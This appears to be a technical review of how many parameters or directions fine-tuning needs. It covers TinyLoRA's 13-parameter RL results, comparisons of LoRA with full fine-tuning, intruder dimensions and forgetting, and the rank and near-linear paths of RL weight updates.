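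Aghajanyan and colleagues also used the intrinsic dimension to explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without simply memorising them. For a model trained inside a d-dimensional slice on m examples, they showed that, with high probability,

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(d/m) is √(207/3,700), or about 0.24. Using all 355 million weights as d would give about 310, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so 0.24 indicates only its rough scale.

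### Learning to reason in 13 parameters

In February 2026, researchers at Meta and two universities reported a far smaller number for RL on a much larger model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a method they call TinyLoRA. In a model of this size, ordinary LoRA trains millions of numbers. TinyLoRA builds the update to each weight matrix W almost entirely from fixed parts:

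$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,R\,V^\top, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Σ holds the largest singular values of the original matrix W, and U and V hold the corresponding singular vectors. The main experiments use two singular values, so U and V each have two columns. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, so R is also 2 × 2. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which control how the update mixes the two strongest directions of W. Several matrices can share these numbers, so training can change as few as one number for the whole model.

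Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, or 196 in total. With 13 trained parameters, about 15 matrices share each one. Every matrix still changes, and nearly all of its weights can change.

Thirteen is not an intrinsic dimension in the original sense, because Li and colleagues drew their directions at random from the whole weight space. TinyLoRA draws its random directions from a space with only four dimensions per matrix, or 784 in total, built from each matrix's top singular directions, the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. In tests on 3B models, widening this space by including more singular directions per matrix made the results worse. Morris and colleagues suspect that the wider space made the few trained numbers harder to optimise.

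They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and an exact-match reward, choosing the best of seven learning rates for each update size. In one set of runs, they trained on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K. The untrained model scored 76%, and the score rose to 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. A single parameter added about 4 points. In another set, they trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the model on six benchmarks:

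| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 54.4 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%. Smaller models needed more parameters. For the 3B model, 16 gave 29% of the gain and 252 gave 80%.

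SFT did much worse than RL with so few parameters. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues conclude that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does for the same performance, where size means the number of trained parameters, not how far the weights moved.

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. In RL, the only useful signal is the reward, and the effects of features that don't change the reward tend to cancel out over many samples. This fits the constraint-counting picture, since copying a text imposes many more constraints than reaching a correct answer. But the source of the text also differed, because the SFT runs used the dataset's own answers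 while the RL runs used text the model wrote. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Without that experiment, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the training method and how much from the source of the text.

### How much the base model already knew

Thirteen parameters are too few to store much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training only changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Their results for Llama models support the view that the starting model matters. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, and in general it needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

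Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, independently tested TinyLoRA on ten models, using a somewhat simpler way of sharing parameters. Training four parameters with GRPO raised the MATH-500 score of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points. Training 256 parameters raised it by 16.9 points, compared with 28.5 for an ordinary LoRA with 81 million. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training four or fewer parameters gained at most 1.9 points.

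The models that improved were mostly those that could already solve many of the problems. Near the start of training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 42% of its training problems correctly, while Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek answered between 1% and 3%. For those three, at least 90% of the groups of four responses were silent groups, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from. Their failure could therefore be due to a lack of signal as well as a lack of directions.

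Kulkarni and colleagues also searched the same slices with Bayesian optimisation, which tries different values of the few parameters and measures the share of problems solved. It needs no gradient or groups of responses, but it did no better than GRPO on the three weak models, whose success rates were so low that it also had little signal to work with. On Qwen2.5-7B with two parameters, it gained 7.1 points on MATH-500, while GRPO gained 2.2. A slice can therefore contain a better model than the one GRPO finds, so a dimension measured with one training method is only an upper limit on the number of directions needed.

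Perhaps the best evidence that the skill was already there comes from comparing sampled answers with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.9% on GSM8K with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding. Training four parameters with GRPO on only the MATH training set raised the sampled score by 8.4 points but lowered the greedy score by 1.1. On MATH-500, the sampled score rose by 7.5 points and the greedy score fell by 0.1. On these two tests, training mostly made the model give its existing best answer more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, gained 9.1 points on GSM8K even with greedy decoding, from a starting score of 68.8%.

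Another problem is that the first row of the table from Morris and colleagues may describe the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, although they trained the instruction-tuned version. They took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, which Kulkarni and colleagues describe as applying GRPO to base models. The untrained scores of 88.2% and 64.6% are also very close to the 88.0% and 64.0% that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for the pretrained model with greedy decoding. If the row does describe the pretrained model, some of the gain credited to the 13 parameters came from instruction tuning. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model had little left to gain, with even ordinary LoRA adding only 2.9 points on MATH-500. However, they used different prompts and limits on answer length, so their results are not conclusive here. The GSM8K runs have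 a separate baseline of 76% and do not depend on the table.

All of these experiments used mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. The hardest of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. A better test would be a task the base model cannot do at all, such as recalling facts it has never seen. The random-label experiment suggests that this would take many more parameters.

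### Sufficient directions and actual directions

A small intrinsic dimension shows that training could have succeeded with few directions, but ordinary training may have used many directions or different ones.

In the toy problem, plain gradient descent on all 1,000 weights reaches the solution nearest the starting weights. Training in a random ten-dimensional slice reaches a different solution, typically 47 times further from the start, and the angle between the two updates is about 89 degrees. Both solutions satisfy all ten constraints exactly. A researcher who knew only that the slice worked could infer almost nothing about the direction of the unrestricted update.

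The number of sufficient directions is also meaningless if the researcher chooses them after training. Any finished update is a single vector, so the direction from the base model to the tuned model is always enough by itself, however complicated the task was. Intrinsic dimension avoids this problem only because the researcher draws the directions at random before training. TinyLoRA avoids it only partly, because it takes its directions from the model's own weights.

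Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their generalisation bound covers only models trained inside a slice. They thought experiments suggested that ordinary training also stays in a low-dimensional space, but said research had not yet shown this. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain bounds for RLVR, because ordinary LoRA has too many parameters. These bounds likewise apply to the compressed model and cannot simply be transferred to a model trained in the usual way.

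The difference also matters for behaviour. All the weights in the toy problem's 990-dimensional solution set satisfy the ten constraints, but they may differ in every other respect. Two language models can likewise have the same GSM8K score and behave differently when a user asks for medical advice. Morris and colleagues compared their small updates with full fine-tuning on mathematics benchmarks, so their results cannot show whether full fine-tuning changed anything else. To find out how many directions an ordinary training run used, a researcher has to examine the update it produced.

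## When a low-rank update matches full fine-tuning

Intrinsic-dimension experiments limit training to random directions in weight space. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead limits the number of directions in which each weight matrix can change, and learns those directions during training. If a low-rank LoRA run scores as well as full fine-tuning, that many directions were enough for the task. Researchers have disagreed about when this happens and how similar the two resulting models are.

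### How LoRA limits the rank

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The developer chooses the rank r and the constant α. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so training begins at the base model. After training, the developer can add the product to W, and the model then runs as fast as the base model.

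For an input x, the update adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the output. A reduces x to r numbers, which become the coefficients in a sum of B's r columns. The change in the output is therefore a combination of the same r columns for every input, so the rank of the update cannot exceed r.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA trains r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers in their place:

| LoRA rank | Trained numbers | Share of the full matrix |
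|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

As with TinyLoRA, nearly all the weights can still change. At rank 1, the weight in row i and column j moves by α·bᵢ·aⱼ.

### The first claim of parity

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, and from this Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning updates also have a low "intrinsic rank". The guess was reasonable, but a low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low rank. Even a step along a single random direction in weight space adds a random matrix to each weight matrix, and a random matrix almost always has full rank.

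"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, while LoRA scored 73.4% with 4.7 million trained parameters and 74.0% with 37.7 million. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, both LoRA runs beat full fine-tuning by about two points.

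Rank had little effect on accuracy. With LoRA on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. With LoRA on the query matrices alone, it was 68.8% and 70.0%, so the choice of matrices made more difference than the rank. Hu and colleagues also compared the directions that rank-8 and rank-64 adapters (the trained pairs A and B) had learned. Only the strongest direction overlapped much, and they suspected that most of the others were noise from training.

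They did not expect low ranks to work for every task. They wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text.

### Larger and harder datasets

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested LoRA on more demanding training. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics in two ways. One was continued pretraining, which means predicting the next token in up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. The other was SFT on 73 million tokens of programming questions or 103 million tokens of mathematics questions, with up to 16 passes over the data. They tried many learning rates for each method and measured progress with HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and GSM8K. These are the best scores:

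| Training | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| SFT, code | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| SFT, mathematics | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, even rank 256 fell well short of full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. In SFT, rank 256 closed the gap, but lower ranks did not always. After four passes over the code questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. Mathematics needed a lower rank, with rank 64 reaching 62.4%. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad instruction dataset, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality and on GSM8K.

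LoRA also caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, at least when the training data was code. After continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the averages were almost equal, at 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 61.6% for LoRA.

Biderman and colleagues note that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned equally well. After SFT on code, the rank-256 LoRA model matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. But full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting after SFT on mathematics, so LoRA has no general advantage.

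Biderman and colleagues also compared how varied the models' answers were by sampling 50 programs for each HumanEval problem and counting the distinct ones. The base model had the highest count, the fully fine-tuned model had the lowest, and the LoRA model fell in between. The measure is crude because it treats two programs that differ only in layout as distinct.

### Equal scores with different weights

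Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the internals of models that had reached similar scores. They used RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, along with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned by other researchers, including Biderman and colleagues.

They found that LoRA often adds strong new directions to a weight matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. To detect these, they take the ten singular vectors of the tuned matrix with the largest singular values and compare each with every singular vector of the base matrix, using the cosine of the angle between them. A vector counts as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a chosen threshold.

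A vector can have low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix, even though those singular vectors together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly across all the singular vectors has a cosine of about 0.016 with each.

LoRA models had many intruders among their top ten directions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced many intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics had none. This is probably because a low-rank update concentrates its length in a few directions, which makes it easier for a new direction to reach the top ten. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the largest singular value of a random full-rank update is only about 3% of that of a rank-1 update of the same length.

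Across RoBERTa runs on one task with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no statistically significant correlation with test accuracy. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy. At high learning rates, however, it produced many intruders and more forgetting. Setting the constant α to 8 at every rank, instead of to 2r, also produced more intruders and more forgetting, though task accuracy was about the same.

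To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,u_i\sigma_i v_i^\top$$

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the intruder's singular vectors and σᵢ is its singular value. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the intruders to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, reducing them to 70% cut forgetting by 33.2% with no loss of accuracy.

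As a control, they shrank a neighbouring direction that the base model already had, and forgetting increased. This shows that the intruders differ from the base model's own directions, but the control is not very strict. The base model relies on its own directions, so weakening them should do damage, whereas shrinking an intruder mostly undoes part of the update. The control therefore cannot separate the harm done by intruders from the harm done by any larger update.

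Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank tested, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks.

Other work confirms that limiting rank is not enough to protect old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA fine-tuning substantially reduced performance on the source domain, and that adding a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation recovered about four percentage points.

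### When LoRA runs out of capacity

In September 2025, John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published a much wider comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every setting. For SFT, they made one pass over Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. They compared losses instead of benchmark scores because losses are less noisy.

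The loss fell along nearly the same line for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank LoRA runs followed this line at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks earliest. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

This helps reconcile the earlier results. On a small dataset, a low-rank adapter can finish training before it runs out of capacity, while 20 billion tokens of code are more than even a rank-256 adapter can learn efficiently. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw the same pattern when training a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up.

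The lowest rank at which LoRA matches full fine-tuning is therefore a rough guide to how much the model has to learn from a dataset. It is useful only if nothing else limits LoRA's performance, and Thinking Machines Lab identified several other factors that can.

Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, can affect whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. This is probably because training a product of two matrices works differently from training one matrix directly. Someone who used only large batches could see this gap and wrongly conclude that the task needs a high-rank update.

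The choice of matrices also matters. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices, and many later projects copied them. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256 on the attention matrices trains about 250 million parameters, and rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices trains about 240 million. The attention-only version did worse despite having slightly more parameters. Applying LoRA to both sets of matrices was no better than applying it to the feed-forward ones alone. The same was true of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token.

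LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Its best rate was about ten times as high, with a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models giving a factor of 9.8. For very short runs, the factor was closer to 15. LoRA learns slowly at first because its B matrix starts at zero, and changes to its A matrix have almost no effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theory for why the factor is about ten in longer runs.

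The best learning rate barely depended on rank, varying by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Part of the reason is the division by r in the LoRA formula. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

All the pieces start the same way, so the first training step changes each by the same amount on average. Dividing the sum of these changes by r, the number of pieces, gives an average whose expected value does not depend on r. Early in training, the loss curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

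### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab found that in RL, even rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL, on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder problems. The lab trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model, rewarding correct answers. It chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

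Schulman argues that the low-rank update matches full fine-tuning because a reward provides only about one bit of information per response, far less than the text of an SFT example. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses to each, so its rewards provided about 320,000 bits by this estimate. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

The researchers then trained the Qwen3-8B base model on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset. LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning trained almost identically when each used its best learning rate, and their scores on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions were also similar. With both methods, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and backtrack. The runs limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so they could have missed differences between the methods that appear only in longer reasoning.

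This is stronger evidence than the TinyLoRA result because the base model was not always Qwen and the comparison with full fine-tuning used the same training set-up. But a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters can change the model in far more ways than 13 shared numbers can. The rank limit applies to each weight matrix separately, and Llama-3.1-8B has 224 of them in its layers.

Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, describes a replication on a different open model, SmolLM3-3B. It used GRPO for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with a learning rate ten times higher for rank-1 LoRA than for full fine-tuning. The two training reward curves matched, but they don't measure performance on new problems. An earlier project, *Tina* (2025), had already used LoRA for RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. According to a later study, Tina's rewards followed those of full fine-tuning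 even at very small ranks.

LoRA has not matched full fine-tuning this closely on every RL task. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze trained Qwen3-4B to sort names over several turns of conversation, and full fine-tuning did slightly better than LoRA. On a task of putting shuffled steps back into a sensible order, the same model did clearly worse with ranks 1 and 4 than with ranks 16 and 64 over 100 training steps. The differences between ranks were larger for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained on mathematics.

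These gaps may reflect learning speed more than capacity. On the reordering task, the reward at rank 1 was still rising when training ended. kalomaze also scaled the LoRA update by α/√r instead of α/r, with the same α at every rank. Under Adam, the averaging argument above implies that rank 64 starts about eight times faster than rank 1 with this scaling. A longer run with a separate learning-rate search at each rank would show whether rank 1 catches up.

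### Equal rewards and different distances

Runs that reach the same reward can still end up at different distances from the base model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, using ranks from 4 to 128, and measured the KL divergence from the starting model during training. The divergence grew with rank in all three models, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

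For the two larger models, a tenfold difference in KL made almost no difference to accuracy. Without a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 68.2% and 68.0%. Gemma-3-1B improved from 48.2% to 52.3%, but with a KL penalty its score fell slightly between the same ranks. The extra movement in the 3B models must have changed something other than the number of correct answers, but the experiment does not show what.

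Rottman and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the KL for a single-layer network with randomly initialised A and B. The limit rises with rank, but they present it as intuition only. An upper limit can rise without the KL itself rising, so the measurements are stronger evidence, though they come from one random seed and 300 steps per run.

Their comparison with full fine-tuning is harder to interpret. On Gemma-3-1B, full fine-tuning without a KL penalty moved at least ten times as far in KL as rank-16 LoRA, and its reward collapsed to zero. They credit the low rank with preventing this collapse. But they held the training settings fixed. If Thinking Machines Lab's factor of ten applies here, a learning rate that suits LoRA is ten times too high for full fine-tuning, which could explain much of the difference. The learning rate could also affect the comparison between ranks if α increased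 with rank, as in the common α = 2r setting.

Low rank does not limit the length of an update either. Multiplying a rank-1 update by 100 leaves its rank at 1. Hu and colleagues measured the length of updates to a GPT-3 query matrix whose Frobenius norm was 61.95. The rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91, or 11% of the matrix's norm, while the rank-64 update had a norm of 3.57, or 6%, so the lower-rank update was nearly twice as long. The rank-4 update also moved the matrix proportionally further than SFT moved the weights of OLMo 2 1B in Altaf's measurements, although one matrix is a rough comparison with a whole model.

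In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) treated LoRA as a low-rank disturbance in a simplified mathematical model of attention. They found signs of a sharp transition from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the disturbance grew. A second transition depended on the number of layers. Their experiments on real models followed the predicted trends, so an adapter with very low rank can still cause forgetting if its norm is large enough.

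## The rank of updates trained without a rank limit

Full fine-tuning sets no limit on rank, so its updates show how many directions ordinary training uses. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports updates with an average rank between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in four released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two trained with RL and two with preference methods such as DPO. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one direction per weight matrix is enough to reproduce nearly all the improvement from RL. These findings can both be true because rank counts every direction equally, however small its contribution.

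### Singular values and effective rank

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes an update as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and adds to the matrix's output along one direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ sets the piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank r is the number of singular values above zero. Researchers often call a piece's share of the squared Frobenius norm the "variance explained".

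Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 update has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.01. Its rank is 4,096, the maximum. But its squared Frobenius norm is 100 + 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 100.41, and the largest singular value accounts for 100 of that, or 99.6%.

Rounding errors mean that computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so software calculates a numerical rank by counting only those above a small tolerance. A common default tolerance for this matrix would be about 0.005 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the small singular values were 0.004 instead of 0.01, the numerical rank would fall from 4,096 to 1, even though the matrix would hardly change.

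Effective rank takes the sizes of the singular values into account, but it has several definitions, so a value is hard to interpret without its formula. One definition, the stable rank, divides the squared norm by the largest squared singular value, which gives 1.004 here. Another divides each singular value by their sum, treats the results as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. This gives about 1,300, because the small singular values add up to 41 while the large one is 10.

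Almost any training run should produce an update with nearly full numerical rank. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the sensitivity of the token's probability to the matrix's output. This product has rank 1, but a training step adds up thousands of such products, each with different vectors. Adam then rescales every entry separately, which usually raises the rank further. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites the rank-1 form of the token gradient as support for the claim that a single direction is important in RL. However, SFT gradients have the same form, and a sum of many rank-1 matrices can have any rank.

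The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured also left most stored weights unchanged. This does not limit their rank much, because a matrix can have full rank with only one nonzero entry in each row, as a diagonal matrix can.

### One direction, amplified

Cai and colleagues took the update to each weight matrix after RL, kept only the rank-1 component with the largest singular value, and added it to the base model. They studied models from several families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained on mathematics. With only these rank-1 updates, the models reached on average 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained models. The result also held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. It won 65% of its games against a Gemini model with the full update and 62% with the rank-1 update.

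But before adding the rank-1 piece, Cai and colleagues rescaled it to the length of the whole update:

$$\Delta \hat{W} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_1}\, \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top = \|\Delta W\|\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

In updates from DAPO, the top piece averaged 19.3% of the length of the full update, or roughly 3.7% of the squared norm. Rescaling it to the full length therefore made it about five times as strong as in the trained model. Cai and colleagues also varied the strength and found that accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full length, still more than three times the original strength. Ye and colleagues, who use the same rescaling, say that the rank-1 piece would otherwise be too small to have an effect.

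The experiment shows that one direction is enough if the model moves several times further along it than it did in training, but not that this part of the actual update produced 99% of the gain. Cai and colleagues also found that several other directions with large singular values improved reasoning substantially on their own, though less than the top one. The full update may therefore combine many small changes with similar effects, and amplifying one may make up for losing the others.

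A single direction could be enough partly because the base model needs little help. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model only the first 20 tokens of a rank-1 model's answer and let it continue, it came close to the fully trained model's performance. Much of the gain seems to come from starting the answer better, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen models could already solve many of these problems.

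They also compared RL with other kinds of training, using different models and datasets. On-policy distillation, in the table below, has a model write text, then trains it to match a stronger model's probabilities on that text.

| Training method | Average length of update | Top direction's share of length | MATH-500 performance recovered, top direction | MATH-500 performance recovered, top 90% of directions |
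|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a stronger model's outputs | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

The top direction's share of the update's length is a poor predictor of how much performance that direction recovers. That share is slightly higher for SFT on a stronger model's outputs than for DPO, but the top direction recovers only 1.5% of the performance for SFT, compared with 62.3% for DPO.

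Recovery falls steadily as the full update gets longer, and the rescaling may be partly responsible. Putting the entire length of a large SFT update into one direction could easily break the model. If these percentages are relative to the fully trained model's accuracy, as in the main experiment, a model that scores 2.5% can solve almost nothing. That would be much worse than the base model, so the low score would reflect damage from the rescaling as well as missing directions.

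Rescaling cannot explain the last column, because keeping 90% of the directions barely changes the update's length. In a random square matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values would hold only about 0.1% of the squared norm, so it is surprising that removing them from an SFT update halves its performance. These results do not show that SFT needs a higher rank than RL.

### Nearly straight paths

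Cai and colleagues also claim that the top direction changes linearly during RL. For each matrix, they used the vector u₁ at successive checkpoints to predict the checkpoints' accuracy, with an average R² (the share of variation that a fitted line explains) of 0.914. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each vector has thousands of coordinates and their method, partial least squares, finds the combination that best tracks accuracy. With only a few dozen checkpoints, even random vectors would give an R² near 1.

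A better test is whether early checkpoints predict later ones. Cai and colleagues built an extrapolation method, AlphaRL, which fits the relation between accuracy and the rescaled top direction, then solves for the update that should reach the final accuracy. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| RL method | 40% of training | 40% of training, then AlphaRL | Full training |
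|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

AlphaRL supplied nearly all the remaining gain for DAPO, about two-thirds for GRPO and half for RLOO, another RL method. Cai and colleagues describe the GRPO and RLOO results as 96% of full performance, but the models had already reached most of that by the 40% mark. The fit also uses accuracy on MATH-500 relative to the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer who stopped early would not know.

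In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured linearity more directly by fitting a straight line to each weight's value during training. In their main RL run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. SFT on the same base model gave values around 0.4, close to the average of about 0.44 for a random walk with no drift. The log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of reasoning texts also changed almost linearly, with "wait" and "but" becoming steadily more likely. The pattern held in 13 set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

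This qualifies the earlier estimate that much of the weight distance in RL could be noise. Over 3,200 updates, a weight that drifts steadily by less than 2% of the learning rate per update would move as far as one that takes random steps the size of the learning rate. A short distance is therefore compatible with weak but consistent training pressure.

Wang and colleagues tested several explanations for the nearly linear paths, but the paths stayed nearly linear when they raised the learning rate tenfold, replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, or started RL from a model without prior SFT. They suggest instead that the reward is so noisy that only patterns common to many successful responses remain after averaging, and report that controlled SFT experiments support this.

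They also offer a mathematical argument. Let p be the probability of a correct response and v the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses. The gradient of p is pv, and GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1−p)), so

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v$$

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor in front of v rises only from 0.5 to 2. If v stays constant, the weights keep moving in the same direction. The proof assumes that the model stays close to its starting point, which keeps v nearly constant, but the experiments are evidence against small weight changes being the main cause of the linearity.

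A straight path does not imply a low rank. If every weight moves at a constant speed, the update after t steps is tM for some fixed matrix M, which can have any rank. Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights without reducing them to one direction per matrix. They report matching ordinary RL with a 6.1-fold speed-up when they periodically returned to actual training.

### What the other directions contribute

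Ye and colleagues tested whether the weaker directions matter by removing them during training. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated update with its rank-1 part. They did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training rewards were clearly lower than in ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower.

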